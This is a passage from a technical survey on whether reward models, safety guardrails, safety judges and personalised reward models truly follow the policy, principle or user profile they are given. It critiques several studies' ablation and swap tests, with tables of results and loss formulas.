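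CPA does nothing to prevent collapse, because it never pairs the same responses with different criteria. A judge trained for one criterion could ignore the criterion's wording and perform just as well. Even if one model handled all six criteria, it could usually pick the right response by scoring general quality, since all six describe something desirable. As with Themis, a model that adds up every quality can correctly rank two responses that differ only in the quality being tested.

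The pairs also differ in more than the criterion. In one example, the original response gives tips for picking a stranger's pocket, and the new one refuses and offers advice on protecting belongings. A judge could learn that refusals pass without learning what makes a response harmful.

Blocking both shortcuts requires changing the response and the principle. The two answers about autumn leaves can provide four yes/no examples:

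| Response | "Be thorough" | "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough answer | yes | no |
| Short answer | no | yes |

A model that reads only the response gets half of these right, and so does one that reads only the principle. Adding a score for the response to a score for the principle doesn't help either. Suppose the model's log-odds of answering "yes" are $q(x,y)+g(p,x)$. The log-odds of the two examples labelled "yes" then have the same sum as those of the two labelled "no", because each sum includes both responses and both principles once. The model therefore can't make the first two positive and the other two negative. Its lowest possible average loss is $\ln 2$, the same as for guessing, so it has to check each response against each principle to do better.

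RPR contains pairs of responses with two opposing criteria, which could supply many such sets of four. But its labels only record which response is better by each criterion. A yes/no label also requires the worse response to fail the criterion, so a developer would have to decide how short an answer must be to count as concise.

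## Safety policies and user profiles: the same tests on other conditioned models

Guardrails, safety judges and personalised reward models also take a written standard as input. A guardrail screens messages or images and blocks those that break a policy. A safety judge checks for policy violations when researchers evaluate a chatbot or an AI agent. A personalised reward model uses a description of a user, or a record of the user's past choices, to predict which of two responses that user would prefer. Most safety policies forbid roughly the same things, and most users like clear and correct answers. Like a collapsed reward model, any of these models can therefore do well on ordinary tests by applying a fixed standard of what is harmful or good.

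Safety policies are only partly comparable to principles. Guardrails and safety judges give a yes/no verdict on a single item, so a policy can change the verdict by making the model stricter about everything. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the same shift would cancel out when two responses are compared. Developers may also want a safety model not to follow some policies, such as one that permits child abuse material, but a reward model has no need to reject a principle like "be concise".

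### Deleting the whole policy or only one rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports two removal tests on models that read a list of rules. The models were Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model tested with and without a written chain of thought, and DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to enforce policies written by users.

When the researchers deleted the whole list, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points, and the models called nearly everything safe. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 27–57% to under 6%.

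A model could produce this result, which looks like strong reliance on the policy, by noticing only that a list is present. Suppose 45 of 100 conversations break a rule, and a guardrail given the list flags whatever seems harmful by its own standard and gets 75 verdicts right. With no list, it calls everything safe and gets 55 right. Its accuracy falls by 20 points even though it never used the content of any rule. "Safe" is also arguably the correct verdict under an empty policy, so the original labels are a poor basis for scoring the model when the list is removed.

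Li and colleagues then took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only the rules each one broke, and kept the rest of the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". The invented guardrail would not change any of its verdicts, because the list is still present and the conversation looks as harmful as before. The table also shows the results of a separate test in which the researchers reordered the rules, which should not affect the verdicts.

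| Model | Verdicts that changed to "safe" without the violated rule | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Verdicts consistent across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

The model trained for the task was the worst at adjusting to the deletion. It still labeled most of these conversations unsafe, although no remaining rule forbade them.

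The 64% for Qwen3-4B is hard to interpret. Its F1 with the full policy was only 27%, so it probably missed most violations, and a verdict that was already "safe" can't change to "safe". If the figure counts such cases, a model that always answered "safe" would score 100%. The comparison between DynaGuard-8B and the thinking version of Qwen3-4B is more reliable because their F1 scores with the full policy were close, at 57% and 55%.

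The researchers did not test the model DynaGuard started from, so their results do not establish their conclusion that training on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. DynaGuard's verdicts also stayed the same after reordering more often than those of Qwen3-4B without thinking. The standard deviations of the consistency scores add no information beyond the means, because a yes/no outcome with a mean of 79.64% must have a standard deviation of 40.27%, the value reported. The researchers nonetheless treat the large standard deviations as a further sign of arbitrary verdicts.

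If a reward model takes several criteria as input, a developer can run the equivalent test by deleting only the criterion that determines which response in a pair is better. If the model takes only one principle, the developer can replace it with an irrelevant one of similar length, so that the input still contains a principle.

LPG is a 4-billion-parameter guardrail that the researchers trained to avoid these failures. Nearly every training example has a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules, which stops the model from memorising lists or positions. But when an example is unsafe, the list always includes the violated rule. A model that flags generally harmful content would fit much of this data without using the rules, because harmful content rarely appears with the relevant rule missing.

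The results leave that possibility open. LPG scored 72.19% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.82% on a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and the violated rules deleted from only 30% of the unsafe examples. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how either model did on the examples with deleted rules.

### Judges with a fixed idea of safety

A judge can also keep its own standard when the policy redefines what counts as unsafe. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 judges: ten general-purpose models and three built for safety work. Newer models have since replaced most of these 13. The study's base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, but allows neutral information about most of these subjects.

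For a judge $f$, prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and two policies $s$ and $s'$, the researchers define steerability as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i\mid s')\neq f(x_i\mid s)\}$$

This is a flip rate, so it means little unless we know how many verdicts should change. Annotators had recorded each prompt's subject and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under every policy.

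Deleting the definition of safety changed average accuracy by no more than 2 points, so the definition was redundant, as the criteria were in Preference Bench. The researchers then tried two altered definitions. One classed all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, and the other classed any mention of the five subjects as unsafe. On a multilingual set of 779 prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%.

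Most of the judges could follow an unusual definition when it didn't compete with what they had learned about safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and other subjects. Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the safety-specific judges, did much worse.

Alloula and colleagues also removed the idea of safety from the task by asking the judges to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", with the same boundaries as before. Steerability more than doubled. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges understood the changed definitions but kept applying a learned boundary between safe and unsafe. The new prompt also lists the conditions for each category more explicitly, so clearer wording may account for some of the improvement.

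More flips did not always mean more accurate verdicts. The neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, which covered two changed policies in five test settings. In one, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. In another, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about chance on this balanced measure.

Judges that followed one variant tended to follow the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, but steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the base policy. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with human labels therefore learns little about whether it will follow a different policy.

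### Real changes of policy and mere rewordings

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that judges of AI agents responded much more strongly to a change in policy. Each judge read a record of an agent's actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe".

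The researchers also reworded a policy without changing its meaning. They altered the syntax, substituted synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front, and three annotators had to agree that each rewording was equivalent. Because a judge can change its verdict when it reads the identical prompt again, they subtracted that rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Extra verdicts changed by rewording |
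|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1%. The paper reports this as the overall maximum, but its detailed results include a higher figure, 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after syntax changes.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, every judge responded several times more strongly to real changes than to rewordings, which contradicts their claim that the two responses are comparable in strength. Sensitivity to wording is still a practical problem, because a few percent of verdicts can decide a close comparison between two agents.

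The paper rates GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, "fragile", even though it showed no extra changes after rewording. The rating is based entirely on the finding that 31% of the verdicts it changed after equivalent rewordings were on clear-cut cases. But this judge changed 6.3% of its verdicts when given the same prompt twice, so rerun noise could explain all the changes.

Alloula and colleagues found that rewording their prompt hardly affected most judges' accuracy. The two results are compatible because accuracy can stay the same when some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

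The large response to the lenient policy does not prove that the judges read the rules in detail. Suppose a judge gives each record a fixed harm score $h(x)$ and uses the policy $P$ only to set a threshold:

$$\text{unsafe if } h(x) > t(P)$$

A lenient policy raises the threshold for calling a record unsafe, so every changed verdict goes from "unsafe" to "safe", as happened with four of the five judges. But the judge still ranks the records by harmfulness in the same order under every policy, as a collapsed model would. The policy that permits self-harm content and forbids sexual content is a better test, because it requires some verdicts to become stricter and others more lenient.

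The number of changed verdicts needs checking too. Weng and colleagues drew their main sample so that people's strict and lenient labels differed in half of the cases. If the 200 cases in this test had the same balance, roughly 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64.

### Training on one image under two policies

A guardrail trained under a single policy can fit its training data without using the policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, fine-tuned an image model on a policy under which every image was safe. The model then labeled every image safe, scoring 100% under that policy and 0% under four others.

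*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an image guardrail whose training data includes reversals. To label each image, three models first recorded facts about it, such as whether it shows an identity card, and the majority answer counted. Written rules then turned those facts into a verdict for each policy. A new policy needs only a new rule applied to the recorded facts, which makes reversals easy to find.

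Two of the privacy policies have opposite rules for passports and selfies. A policy for sharing photos socially blocks passports and allows selfies, while a policy for an identity check allows passports and blocks selfies. The four combinations of policy and image work like the four yes/no examples built from the autumn leaves answers.

To calculate their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, the researchers have a model judge the same image under policies that require opposite verdicts. The model gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0%, and one that answers at random scores about 25%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing guardrail, had an average F1 of 59.2% on the benchmark but a Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6% and the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard scored 72.1%.

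Its training has two stages. The model first learns from prompts in which the order and labels of the policies vary at random, so it can't rely on their position. It then trains on boundary pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. An extra term in the loss compares the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\; m-[s(x,P_{\text{block}})-s(x,P_{\text{allow}})]\big)$$

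Here $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe", and $m$ is the margin by which the blocking policy should raise it.

| Training | Average F1, 3B model | Average F1, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, policies in fixed form | 64.6% | 65.7% |
| First stage, policies randomised | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Boundary pairs added, without the pair loss | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Boundary pairs added, with the pair loss | 66.7% | 76.9% |

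Training on boundary pairs without the pair loss made both models worse than they were after the first stage. Similarly, ordinary training on reversed preferences weakened the reward model of Mao and colleagues.

The second stage raised the 7B model's Policy Shift Score from 57.5% to 70.4% on policies absent from training, but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% on familiar kinds of policy. The 3B model did not improve on the new policies.

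The pair loss also leaves a shortcut. If the score is $q(x)+g(P)$, the image term $q(x)$ cancels, and the model can satisfy the loss by learning which policies are strict. Two privacy policies used only in training would allow this. The property-listing policy blocks everything the product-review policy blocks, plus QR codes, so whenever the two disagree about an image, the property-listing policy blocks it. The passport and selfie policies would rule out this shortcut, but the researchers keep the identity-check policy for testing. The other parts of the loss, which train the verdict on each prompt, may limit the problem.

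After the first stage, the 7B PolicyShiftGuard trained to write out its reasoning had an average F1 of 64.0%, against 72.9% for the version trained to give only a verdict. But reasoning helped models without PolicyShiftGuard's training. It raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6% to 29.8%, and it similarly made Qwen3-4B respond better to a deleted rule.

### Finding the relevant line in a user profile

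A model can also appear to ignore a standard because it fails to find the part that applies. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with user profiles. A full profile has about 200 statements of the user's values, based on answers to the World Values Survey, and four about style, such as a preference for warm or concise replies. The model has to pick the response that suits the user.

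The best model's accuracy was 42% with no profile and about 75% with the full one. With only the lines relevant to the question, the best models scored above 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from those lines. The relevant lines still contained enough information to choose correctly, so most of the errors with the full profile probably came from difficulty in finding or weighing them.

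A reward model given a single short principle doesn't face this difficulty, but one given a long rubric does. Retesting the model with only the deciding criterion would help a developer distinguish the two faults. If the verdict is still wrong, the rubric's length didn't cause the error.

In some pairs, one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When not told which mattered more, all six models tended to choose style, by an average margin of about 33 percentage points. The imbalance in the profile did not cause this, because the models still favoured style when the profile had four statements of each kind. Style preferences are also part of the profile, so this fault is different from collapse. A model that follows only the easier part of a standard will still pass a swap test if the test changes only that part.

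Without a profile, the models also scored secular answers above religious ones, and most scored long answers above short ones. Testing a model with a profile that matches these preferences therefore can't show whether the model uses the profile.

### Reversing a user's past choices

Some personalised reward models read examples of a user's past choices instead of a description. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two small models of this kind, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They swapped only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14.05% of the previously correct predictions changed.

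A removal test gave the opposite impression. On one dataset, the smaller model's training accuracy was 97.06% with the history and 48.44% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use other clues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. The test results support this explanation, because the model with the history scored only 53.33% on new pairs from the same dataset. It had probably used the history to recognise training examples and recall their labels. A developer who ran only the removal test on training data would have concluded that the model relied heavily on the user's preferences.

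Their remedy, P-TTT, writes each past choice into a small part of the model's weights before it scores anything new. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses in past choice $i$. The update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $v$ is a direction derived from the layer that produces the reward. The update raises the reward of new responses that resemble the user's past choices and lowers it for those that resemble the rejected ones. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every update.

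The researchers prove, for a simplified model with one such layer, that swapping the labels also reverses the effect on a new pair. If the updates change one response's lead over the other from $M_0$ to $M_0+\Delta$, swapping the labels makes it $M_0-\Delta$ instead. The verdict therefore changes only if $|\Delta| > |M_0|$, meaning the user's history outweighs the model's general preference. In the experiments, 77.81% of the correct predictions changed.

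Since the method builds in this reversal, the flip rate alone is weak evidence that the method captures what users want. Accuracy on new pairs is a better check, and for the smaller model it rose from 53.33% to 75.40% on the dataset above and by 3.5 and 10.2 points on two others. All three datasets use simulated users.

P-TTT can't use a written principle such as "be concise" alone, because it also needs pairs of chosen and rejected responses. A developer would first have to collect or generate some pairs for each principle, which would make changing the standard less convenient than just editing a sentence.
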